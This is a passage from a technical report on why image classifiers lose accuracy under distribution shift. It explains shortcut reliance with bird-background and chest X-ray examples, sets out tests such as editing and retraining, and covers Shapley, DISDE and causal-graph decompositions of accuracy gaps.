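Rebuilding a dataset can show that its images were unusually typical, but not whether a classifier recognises the bird or the water behind it. In the third case of the opening example, the classifier was right on 95% of images whose background agreed with the label and on 35% of the others. Let a be the accuracy on agreeing images, d the accuracy on disagreeing images, and s the share of images that agree. Then

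accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × d = d + s × (a − d)

If a and d are the same in both datasets, subtracting the target accuracy from the source accuracy gives

accuracy gap = (a − d) × (source share − target share)

For the birds, the agreeing share falls from 11/12 to 2/3, so the gap is 0.60 × 0.25 = 15 points.

Because the gap is a product, it is zero whenever the share of agreeing images stays the same, however much less accurate the classifier is on disagreeing images. If 11/12 of the target images also agree, as can happen when both datasets come from photographers with the same habits, the classifier scores 90% on both but still gets only 35% of the disagreeing images right. If every target image agrees, the target accuracy is 95% and the gap is −5 points.

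The formula also helps in choosing a target dataset. If half of the target images agree, the gap is 25 points, and if only 1/12 agree, it is 50. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and effusion was correlated with the patient's sex in training. Removing the correlation from the test images had only a small effect on the scores, but reversing it made the reliance clearly visible. A reversed test set is therefore good for detecting reliance, but it exaggerates the gap that most real targets would produce. (On some subsets of this kind, better models even do worse, as "Comparing many models on the same two datasets" explains.)

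### Shared shortcuts in question answering

The best evidence on how often testing on a second dataset fails to reveal reliance on a spurious feature comes from research on text, not images. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on a dataset called SQuAD to find the answer to a question in a passage. They measured reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, and calculated how much the models' accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

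They then ranked the models by this drop and by accuracy on each of five other datasets. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary in-domain accuracy on SQuAD had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by reliance. Three of the out-of-domain datasets did slightly better, but SearchQA had a τ of only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. Someone choosing a model by its accuracy on either of these two would have learned less about shortcuts than from the in-domain test. (The in-domain test may have an advantage here, because its accuracy and the measure of reliance come from the same SQuAD questions.)

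Part of the explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on the other datasets, most relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD. The average drop was 16.2% after training on SearchQA and 15.3% after training on TriviaQA, compared with 3.2% after training on SQuAD. But accuracy on TriviaQA tracked reliance most closely, so shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the unusual formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also matter.

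The zero-gap formula applies to any kind of input, but these figures don't show how often pairs of image datasets share a spurious feature.

### Correlated, scarce and unseen backgrounds

A classifier can also fail on an unusual background without treating the background as a clue to the label. Four invented source datasets of 1,000 photographs illustrate the difference:

| Source dataset | Land bird on land | Land bird on water | Water bird on land | Water bird on water |
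|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Scarce background | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Unseen background | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Scarce class | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |

Wiles and colleagues call the second problem low-data drift and the third unseen data shift. For the third, they also require at least two different backgrounds in training, such as forest and grassland, so that the classifier can learn that background doesn't matter. SubpopBench, a set of benchmarks that Yang and colleagues published in 2023, also covers several such problems. These include attribute imbalance (the second row) and class imbalance (the fourth), according to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024).

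Three of the four datasets have groups with only 50 photographs, and the other has groups with none, so a classifier trained on any of them could do badly on its worst group. But the background predicts the label only in the first dataset. The mutual information between background and label, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, is 0.53 bits in that dataset and zero in the rest.

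The pattern of errors also helps to tell the problems apart. A classifier that treats water as a sign of a water bird will have higher recall on water than on land for water birds, and the reverse for land birds. If water is only unfamiliar, recall will usually be lower on water for both kinds of bird. A real dataset can have several of these problems at once.

### Accuracy by group

The tests for reliance below are roughly in order of strength. The simplest is to record the suspected feature for every test image and compute accuracy for each combination of label and feature. This requires no new images or retraining.

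Li and colleagues report average and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A standard classifier was 88.8% accurate on average but only 32.2% accurate on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and very few training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 92.4%, and worst-group accuracy was 50.5%.

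Neither difference proves that the classifier relies on the spurious feature, since the images in the worst group may be harder to classify. They may also be rarer in the training data, so the classifier has had fewer examples from which to learn what blond hair looks like on a man.

A different classifier can give some idea of how hard the images are. The generative classifier that Li and colleagues trained, which did well on the tumour slides in an earlier section, got 79.4% on its worst group in Waterbirds. Most of the standard classifier's drop in accuracy there can't be due to information missing from the images. On CelebA the generative classifier got 69.4%, so difficulty could explain more of the drop.

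A well-known medical example is pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

The interpretation of such a difference depends on the negative images in the comparison. If both figures use the same negatives, few of which show a drain, a network that uses the drain as a sign of disease will score higher on the drained patients. If the drained patients are instead compared with negatives that also show drains, the drain can't help the network rank positives above negatives, and the difference must come from something else. For example, the drained patients might have had a larger pneumothorax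 to begin with, which could be easier to see.

### Editing or masking the feature

Editing the images measures reliance directly, because it changes the feature without changing the object. For the birds, you could cut each bird out of a photograph whose background matches its type and paste it onto the opposite kind of background. As a control, you could paste the same bird onto a different background of the same kind as the original, which shows how much cutting and pasting alone lowers accuracy.

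Suppose accuracy is 95% on the original photographs, 92% in the control and 52% on the opposite background. The opposite background then lowers accuracy by 40 points relative to the control. The full difference between agreeing and disagreeing images was 60 points, so the other 20 points must come from something else, such as birds in unusual places being harder to see. If those figures hold in both datasets, reliance on the background accounts for 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 points of the 15-point gap.

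The results need to be reported separately for each class. If you put water behind every bird, recall may rise for water birds and fall for land birds by the same amount, and the average will not show either change.

Masking replaces the feature with something neutral, such as a grey background. This avoids having to find a realistic substitute, but a bird on plain grey is unlike any training image, so the classifier may fail because the image is unfamiliar. Masking can also leave a trace of the feature. For example, painting over a chest drain may leave a smooth stripe in the same shape.

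### Showing only the feature

The reverse experiment removes the bird and keeps the background. If the classifier still labels most of the empty landscapes with the missing bird's class, the background alone can determine its answer. But two other explanations need checking. The filled-in area may still show the bird's outline, and a classifier that answers "land bird" by default will be right on every land bird, whatever the background.

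Even a clear result doesn't show how much the classifier uses the background when a bird is visible, because it may use the background only when the image has no other cues. The test is most useful alongside image editing.

A common variation trains a new classifier on the feature alone. This measures how well the feature predicts the label in the dataset. A feature must predict the label to be a useful shortcut, but the original classifier may still have ignored it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used such classifiers and found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three other collections.

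### Retraining without the correlation

The last test varies the supposed cause by training one classifier on data with the correlation and another on data without it, then comparing their accuracy gaps. The two training sets need the same number of images, or the comparison will mix the effect of the correlation with the effect of training set size.

In the first row of the table of invented datasets, each of the two disagreeing groups has 50 photographs, so a set without the correlation can have at most 50 from each of the four groups, or 200 in all. The matching correlated set has 90 from each agreeing group and 10 from each disagreeing group. Both sets contain 100 of each kind of bird and background, so only the correlation differs.

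If the gap shrinks without the correlation, the correlation may have been contributing to it, or the second classifier may have learned more about what disagreeing images look like because it saw five times as many of them. Repeating the editing test on both classifiers would separate these explanations. Results from 200 photographs will vary from run to run, and they come from two new classifiers, which may behave differently from the one that produced the original gap.

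Balancing the data may not remove all reliance on a spurious feature. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* reports that, across three medical datasets, combining rebalanced data with a training method that separates the features for the disease from those for the confounder gave the most consistent results.

### Pneumonia and hospital identity

Researchers have applied several of these tests to chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They also tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The scores are AUROCs:

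| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. In nearly three quarters of the image pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so a network can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

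A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

These results show that the shortcut was available and useful. To test whether it affected the pneumonia networks, Zech and colleagues retrained them on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

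| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The third column follows from the prevalences, assuming the pooled test images have the same imbalance as the training images. The pooled score rises as the imbalance grows, whichever hospital has more pneumonia. The training sets have the same size and overall prevalence, so this is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

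It's less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse elsewhere. The score in Indiana fell from 0.732 with balanced training to 0.641 in the last row, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals of 0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730 overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana despite also having the largest drop there. Much of that drop came from an inflated pooled score.

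Other possible causes of the accuracy gaps were not separated from one another. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled as pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Hospital identity can't explain the gaps of the networks trained at a single hospital, because all their training images came from that hospital.

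A network could still use a shortcut within one hospital. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. They didn't test whether the pneumonia networks used this difference, and they didn't edit the metal tokens.

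### COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did edit such markers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They rebuilt a kind of dataset that many COVID-19 detectors had used. All the positive X-rays came from one collection, largely figures in scientific papers, and all the negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. The dataset had no positive images from the NIH, or negative images from the other collection, to use for testing or retraining.

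The networks did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did much worse on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations for the gap. It also appeared with simpler models, and when they counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They concluded that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation. But they didn't match contrast or sharpness between the datasets, so part of the gap could come from unfamiliar image quality.

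To find features to edit, they made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, and sometimes the shoulders or the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the negative image's odds by about a million. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners also raised the log odds by 6.57.

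This is good evidence that the markers affected the network's output for these images. However, the figures come from only one pair, so they don't show how many predictions across the dataset depend on markers. Random patches are also an imperfect control, because few of them contain text or sharp edges. Swapping markers between two negative images would be a better control.

The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the markers and image borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers' predictions usually changed for the altered images. Because the network made these changes together, the test can't show how much each one contributed to the change in predictions.

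DeGrave and colleagues also found a likely example of the zero-gap case in images. Differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one dataset to the other, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. If such a feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it will raise the external score too. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they assume that shortcuts caused all of the lost half, and they didn't measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts that both datasets share.

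### Chest X-ray studies since 2025

Larger comparisons have confirmed that chest X-ray classifiers often do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, but have not isolated the reason. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets and tested every network on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, which removed one known difference between the datasets. One type, DenseNet161, had an AUROC of 0.944 on PadChest and 0.646 on CheXpert after training on PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

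The study also trained a network that identified the source dataset almost perfectly, compared results by age and sex, and had two radiologists check some of the labels. The radiologists often disagreed with the labels. These findings are consistent with shortcuts, but also with differences in patients, equipment and labels. The study didn't separate these possible causes, because it didn't edit images or retrain the classifier on data with a suspected correlation removed.

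Class frequencies differed too. After the researchers had balanced the data somewhat, pneumothorax made up about 10% of the CheXpert images and 0.2% of the PadChest images. This difference affects AUPRC, one of their main metrics, but not AUROC. Both metrics are uncertain on PadChest, however, because it had only 48 images of pneumothorax. That leaves about five in its test set, and these determine a sixth of the average score.

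Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the choice of datasets matters more than the type of network, but some of their results make this hard to judge. Two types of network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, scored 0.872 and 0.875 on that dataset, but 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan trained each type once per dataset, so the gap on PadChest could come from the networks' design or from chance in training.

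*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses a more direct test by group, with no disagreeing images in the training set. All 143 training images with an enlarged heart were taken from front to back, and all 132 normal ones from back to front. The test set includes 25 enlarged hearts and 28 normal ones taken from the opposite view. Low accuracy on these images would suggest reliance on the view, but a front-to-back X-ray also makes the heart look larger, so they are harder to judge. With groups this small, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points.

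*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) returns to chest drains and treats the problem as one of prevalence. Pneumothorax is far more common among patients with a drain, so a classifier learns to assign those patients a higher probability of having it. The paper adjusts the probabilities separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups, and reports much better results than earlier methods. It tests each group by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the disease is present. This adjustment can remove a learned preference for one group, but it can't make a small pneumothorax easier to see, so ranking patients within each group may still be difficult.

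### Disagreement between benchmarks

Researchers usually compare training methods for reducing reliance on spurious features by their worst-group accuracy on benchmarks such as Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues found that the ranking of methods often differs between benchmarks. In results that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of photographs showing objects in different surroundings. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

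Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of backgrounds, failed all three. A standard classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across ImageNetBG's groups, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

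To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they compare two models on the worst group. One has standard training, and the other gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group:

K = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted model / their probability under the standard model)

A high K means that reweighting helps a lot, which they interpret as a sign that the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to its backgrounds.

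The low K for NICO++ suggests that its worst group is hard mainly for other reasons. NICO++ and Waterbirds may therefore disagree because they measure different things, and averaging their scores would hide this. But K doesn't measure only spurious correlation. Reweighting by group also gives more weight to a scarce class or background, so K could be high even in a dataset where the background and the label are independent.

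Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a training method using the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own dataset. Computing K requires labels for the suspected feature, and K becomes less reliable when those labels are wrong. Anyone with these labels can also measure their classifier's accuracy on each group in their own images, which is more informative about the classifier than its training method's rank on Waterbirds.

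## Dividing the gap among its causes

A test for reliance covers one suspected cause, but a real gap usually has several. To divide the gap among them, an experimenter has to correct the causes both separately and together, because their combined effect rarely equals the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a bird classifier scores 88% on the source dataset and 61% on the target, a gap of 27 points. The experimenter matches the target's class mix to the source's by reweighting, matches its contrast by editing the images, and then does both. The invented results are:

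| Target test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% |
| Class mix matched | 67% |
| Contrast matched | 70% |
| Both matched | 80% |

Together the two corrections recover 19 points and leave a residual gap of 8. The contribution of each depends on which is applied first. Correcting class mix recovers 6 points if it is done first (61% to 67%) and 10 if it is done after contrast (70% to 80%). Correcting contrast recovers 9 points if it is done first and 13 if it is done second.

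Land birds make up 75% of the source and 25% of the target. Matching the contrast raises recall from 70% to 85% for land birds, but only from 58% to 65% for water birds, so it raises accuracy more when land birds have most of the weight. It also widens the difference in recall between the two groups from 12 points to 20, so shifting weight towards land birds raises accuracy more after the contrast has been matched.

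A standard compromise is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide joint winnings among the players of a cooperative game. Each cause gets its average contribution over all possible orders of the causes. Here class mix gets (6 + 10)/2 = 8 points and contrast gets (9 + 13)/2 = 11. With two causes, this splits the 4-point interaction equally, as in the decomposition into class mix and recall. Reporting 6 points for class mix alone, 9 for contrast alone and 4 for the interaction takes three numbers instead of two, but it shows how large the interaction is.

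The residual also depends on the order, because it is whatever remains after the other corrections. The experimenter can get a second estimate by adjusting the source images instead, giving them the target's class mix and contrast. If this lowers source accuracy from 88% to 72%, the residual is 11 points rather than 8. All these figures need bootstrap confidence intervals, and each round should compute every accuracy from the same resampled images.

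### Three or more causes

Suppose the birds are also smaller in the target photographs, and the experimenter crops the photographs so that the birds fill as much of the picture as in the source. There are now eight combinations to measure:

| Corrected on the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| Framing | 62% |
| Class mix | 67% |
| Class mix and framing | 68% |
| Contrast | 70% |
| Contrast and framing | 75% |
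| Class mix and contrast | 80% |
| All three | 85% |

Cropping gains 1 point when the birds are faint and 5 once the contrast is right, so the gain from a correction depends on the order. The three causes can be corrected in six orders, with each cause first, second and last in two of them. Correcting the contrast gains 9 points when done first, 13 when second and 17 when last, so its Shapley value, the average over the six orders, is 13. Class mix gets 8 and framing gets 3, which leaves 3 points unexplained.

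Measuring framing reduced the residual by 5 points, of which 3 were attributed to framing and 2 to contrast. This raised the Shapley value for contrast from 11 to 13, although the contrast measurements hadn't changed. A cause's share therefore depends on which other causes are measured, so two teams that measure different sets of causes can report different shares for the same pair of datasets without either having made a mistake.

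The work also grows quickly, since n causes require 2ⁿ accuracies. Five causes require 32, and with more than five, researchers usually average over a random sample of orders.

### What the residual gap contains

The 8 points that remain after correcting for class mix and contrast include the effects of everything the experimenter didn't correct, so they may not all be due to spurious features. The target birds may be harder to recognise even for a classifier trained on such photographs. More of the target's labels may be wrong, or the source's annotators may have kept only typical pictures. The matching may also be imperfect, as it is for hazy photographs.

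The contributions to the gap can have opposite signs. If reliance on the background lowers accuracy by 12 points but the target photographs are otherwise easier and raise it by 4, the residual is 8 points. Even a residual of zero would not rule out reliance on the background, since easier photographs could offset its effect.

Correcting for one cause of the gap can also remove loss that comes from reliance on a spurious feature. If low contrast was correlated with one of the classes in the source, some of the 11 points attributed to contrast come from such reliance. Reweighting the classes can have the same effect. Suppose every land bird in the target is on land, but half of the water birds are too, and the classifier mistakes those water birds for land birds. These errors make up 37.5% of the target images. Reweighting water birds from 75% to 25% of the target reduces the errors to 12.5%,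 so most of the loss caused by the background is counted as an effect of class mix. Measuring the reliance requires a direct test, such as editing the background.

### Comparing accuracy on shared images

The factorial experiment requires a way to correct each cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method, DISDE, that needs no image editing. It estimates how much of the gap arises on images that could have come from either dataset.

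Let p(x) and q(x) be how often image x occurs in the source and in the target. The *shared distribution* s(x) gives most weight to images that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

An image that is missing from either dataset gets no weight. The method then computes four accuracies: on the source, on source images reweighted to the shared distribution, on target images reweighted to the shared distribution, and on the target. The steps from each accuracy to the next add up to the gap:

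- The *familiar-image term* is the source accuracy minus the reweighted source accuracy. It's large if the target has more of the images that were already hard in the source.
- The *same-image term* is the reweighted source accuracy minus the reweighted target accuracy. Both use the same mix of images.
- The *unfamiliar-image term* is the reweighted target accuracy minus the target accuracy. It's large if the classifier does badly on images that are rare or absent in the source.

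In an invented example, there are only four kinds of photograph:

| Kind of photograph | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up by day | 60% | 20% | 50% | 95% | 93% |
| Distant by day | 20% | 60% | 50% | 85% | 83% |
| At a feeder | 20% | 0% | 0% | 90% | – |
| At night | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 58% |

The formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.15 for close-ups and the same for distant birds, so each makes up half of the shared distribution. Accuracy is 92% on the source, 90% on the reweighted source, 88% on the reweighted target and 80% on the target. The familiar-image and same-image terms are 2 points each, and the unfamiliar-image term is 8, mostly because of the night photographs.

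With real images nobody knows p(x) and q(x), but a dataset classifier can supply the weights:

1. Train a classifier to tell source images from target images, using equal numbers of each.
2. For every image it wasn't trained on, record t, the probability it gives that the image came from the target.
3. Weight each source image by t and each target image by 1 − t.
4. Compute the four accuracies and subtract.

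This works because a perfect dataset classifier gives t = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], and multiplying p(x) by t gives the shared distribution. In the example, close-ups are three times as common in the source, so t is 25% for a close-up. If the two datasets have different numbers of images, the weights need a correction like the prior correction for class mix.

The dataset classifier's probabilities have to be accurate. If it learned nothing and output 50% for every image, all the weights would be equal, and the entire gap would be attributed to the same-image term.

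Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records, where they could create a known cause of accuracy loss. The models predicted whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.4 points on the general population, and the unfamiliar-image term (here, unfamiliar people) accounted for 17.2 of those points. In another test, they hid people's education from a model trained in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The same-image term accounted for 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost.

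The terms are meant to suggest a remedy, such as reweighting the training data for familiar images or collecting new data for unfamiliar ones, but they don't always indicate which remedy will work. When the training data overrepresented young people but also included others, the unfamiliar term still accounted for 5.2 points of a gap of about 7.5. Yet reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues consider the line between familiar and unfamiliar somewhat arbitrary.

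### Replacing the image with a description

The method works equally well if another variable Z replaces the image x. Z can be a label, a scanner model, features computed by a network, or a rough description like the kinds of photograph in the table. The dataset classifier then takes only Z as input, and the same-image term compares images with the same Z.

The choice of Z determines what that term means. If Z is the whole image, accuracy on a given image can differ between the datasets only if its label does, because a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. If Z is a description such as "close-up by day", the term also includes the effect of everything the description leaves out, such as haze and background.

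If Z is the label, the method separates the effect of class mix from the effect of recall. In the example at the start of this section, land birds make up 75% of the source and 25% of the target, so the shared distribution is half land birds and half water birds. Suppose recall on the source is 92% for land birds and 76% for water birds, which gives the source accuracy of 88%. On the unedited target, recall is 70% for land birds and 58% for water birds.

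- Source accuracy: 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 76% = 88%
- Source recalls, shared mix: 0.50 × 92% + 0.50 × 76% = 84%
- Target recalls, shared mix: 0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 58% = 64%
- Target accuracy: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 58% = 61%

The change in class mix accounts for 4 + 3 = 7 points, and the lower recalls account for 20. The Shapley value for class mix was 8 because it averaged over the target recalls before and after contrast correction, whereas this calculation uses the source recalls and the uncorrected target recalls. With more than two classes, or shares that aren't mirror images, the shared mix also differs from the simple average of the two mixes.

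### Datasets that hardly overlap

Using the raw pixels as Z usually fails. Two datasets almost never contain the same photograph, and a good dataset classifier can often identify which dataset nearly every image came from, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Almost all the weights would then be close to zero, and the estimate would depend on the few images that the classifier could not assign confidently to either dataset.

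The *effective sample size* measures how serious this is. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 9,900 source images have a weight of 0.001 and 100 have a weight of 0.5, the 10,000 images have an effective sample size of about 143. The 100 heavily weighted images are also unlikely to be typical, since something made them look like images from the other hospital.

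Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't valid if the datasets don't overlap at all. More images of the same kinds would not fix this. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of how labels change for a given image can take any value when the target contains images that the source can't. For example, if the source has no night photographs, we can't tell from it how its annotators would have labelled one.

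They propose comparing similar images instead. *Optimal transport* finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement, which pairs each source image mainly with similar target images. The change in labels is then the average difference between the labels of paired images, which is defined even without overlap. For example, a night photograph might be paired with the dimmest photographs in the source. The result depends on the features used to measure similarity, and it bounds the error on the target rather than dividing an observed gap.

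### Satellite images and domain adaptation

Cai and colleagues avoided raw pixels in their own image experiment, which used satellite images from FMoW. The source and target images differ in date and in the share that comes from each region of the world. The researchers wanted to know why *DANN*, a method designed for such shifts, does no better there than standard training.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It learns features that identify the class of a source image but make it hard to tell whether an image comes from the source or the target. These features are meant to help a classifier work equally well on both.

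The researchers took three trained models of each type from the WILDS benchmark. They used the features from each model's last layer before classification as Z. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell source features from target features. They computed the three terms on images that neither the models nor this classifier had trained on. The table shows the averages in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

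| Term | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 2.82 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| Same features | −0.04 (0.40) | 5.29 (0.40) |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.62 (0.15) | 1.49 (0.13) |
| Total gap | 7.40 | 7.03 |

As intended, DANN reduced the loss due to differences in the features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But 5.3 points appeared in the same-features term, so the gap hardly changed. Both types of model compute their answer from these features, so images with the same features get the same answer. A loss in this term therefore means that the same features more often accompany a different class in the target. DANN seems to have made the two datasets' features more similar partly by giving target images the features of the wrong class.

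A difference in class mix would be enough to cause this. Suppose a bird classifier is perfect on a source dataset that is 80% land birds, and the target dataset is 20% land birds. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, the classifier must answer "land bird" for 80% of the target images too. At best, it gets all the land birds and a quarter of the water birds right, for an accuracy of 40%. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether this happened on FMoW, though they could have started by using the label as Z.

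The figures are precise, but they're less comparable than they look. Z differs between the columns because each model has its own features. Logistic regression may also miss differences in DANN's features that a stronger dataset classifier would find, and any difference it misses counts towards the same-features term. The −0.04 for standard training means that the changes in the images that mattered were visible in the features, not that the images didn't change.

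### Attribution with a causal graph

The three terms don't distinguish the effect of a new camera from that of a new background. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap among a longer list of causes by combining Shapley values with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph splits the joint distribution into factors. If the birds' species influences the background and both influence the image, the factors are p(y), p(a | y) and p(x | y, a), the same ones as at the start of this report.

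Each factor is a player in Shapley's game. To find the accuracy when only some factors have changed, the method weights each source image by how much more common it would be after the change:

weight = product, over the changed factors, of (target probability / source probability)

Dataset classifiers estimate these ratios. The Shapley values add up to the whole gap, and a factor that is the same in both datasets gets zero. The points assigned to p(a | y) would be those lost because the mix of backgrounds for each species differs in the target. They would still include the extra difficulty of classifying birds in unusual places.

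In the method of Zhang and colleagues, an image that is 100 times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 100, so a few images can dominate the estimate. In DISDE, no image can have a weight above 1 before rescaling. The method of Zhang and colleagues also requires the source to contain every kind of image that the target does.

How the gap is divided depends on the causal graph, which is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a number Y as φ times another number X, and whose error is the squared difference. In one scenario, Y causes X, and the mean of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y, and the mean of X moves by the same amount. The average error changes by (1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²) in both scenarios, but the shift in Y accounts for all of that change in the first and the shift in X accounts for all of it in the second.

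Data from both datasets can sometimes show which causal graph is correct, because only under the correct graph does one factor change while the other stays the same. This doesn't work when the photographs are clear enough for the image to determine the label, because a change in class mix alone is then both label shift and covariate shift. The gap is attributed to class mix if the graph has the species determining the image, and to the images if it has annotators deriving the label from the image. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* studies a broader assumption, under which covariate shift and label shift can occur together and the ratio of target to source probabilities is an image factor times a label factor. But when the image determines the label, the label factor can be moved into the image factor without changing the ratio, so this split isn't unique either.

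Zhang and colleagues applied their method to Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, using a graph in which the image determines the label. For each of the five hospitals, they trained a linear classifier on features from an ImageNet network and tested it on the other four. The method attributed most of the accuracy loss to changes in p(x) and little to changes in p(y | x). This is plausible because what counts as a tumour shouldn't vary much between hospitals. However, p(x) combines differences in stain colour, scanner, patients and stage of disease. The method also requires the source to contain every kind of target image, which is doubtful for a hospital whose slides look unusual.

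The method is more useful with recorded variables. In a test on intensive-care records, Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When they added older patients and retrained, the rise in error shrank by 36.6%. Acting on an attribution and checking the result is a good way to test it, but few studies of this kind do so.

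### Finer decompositions

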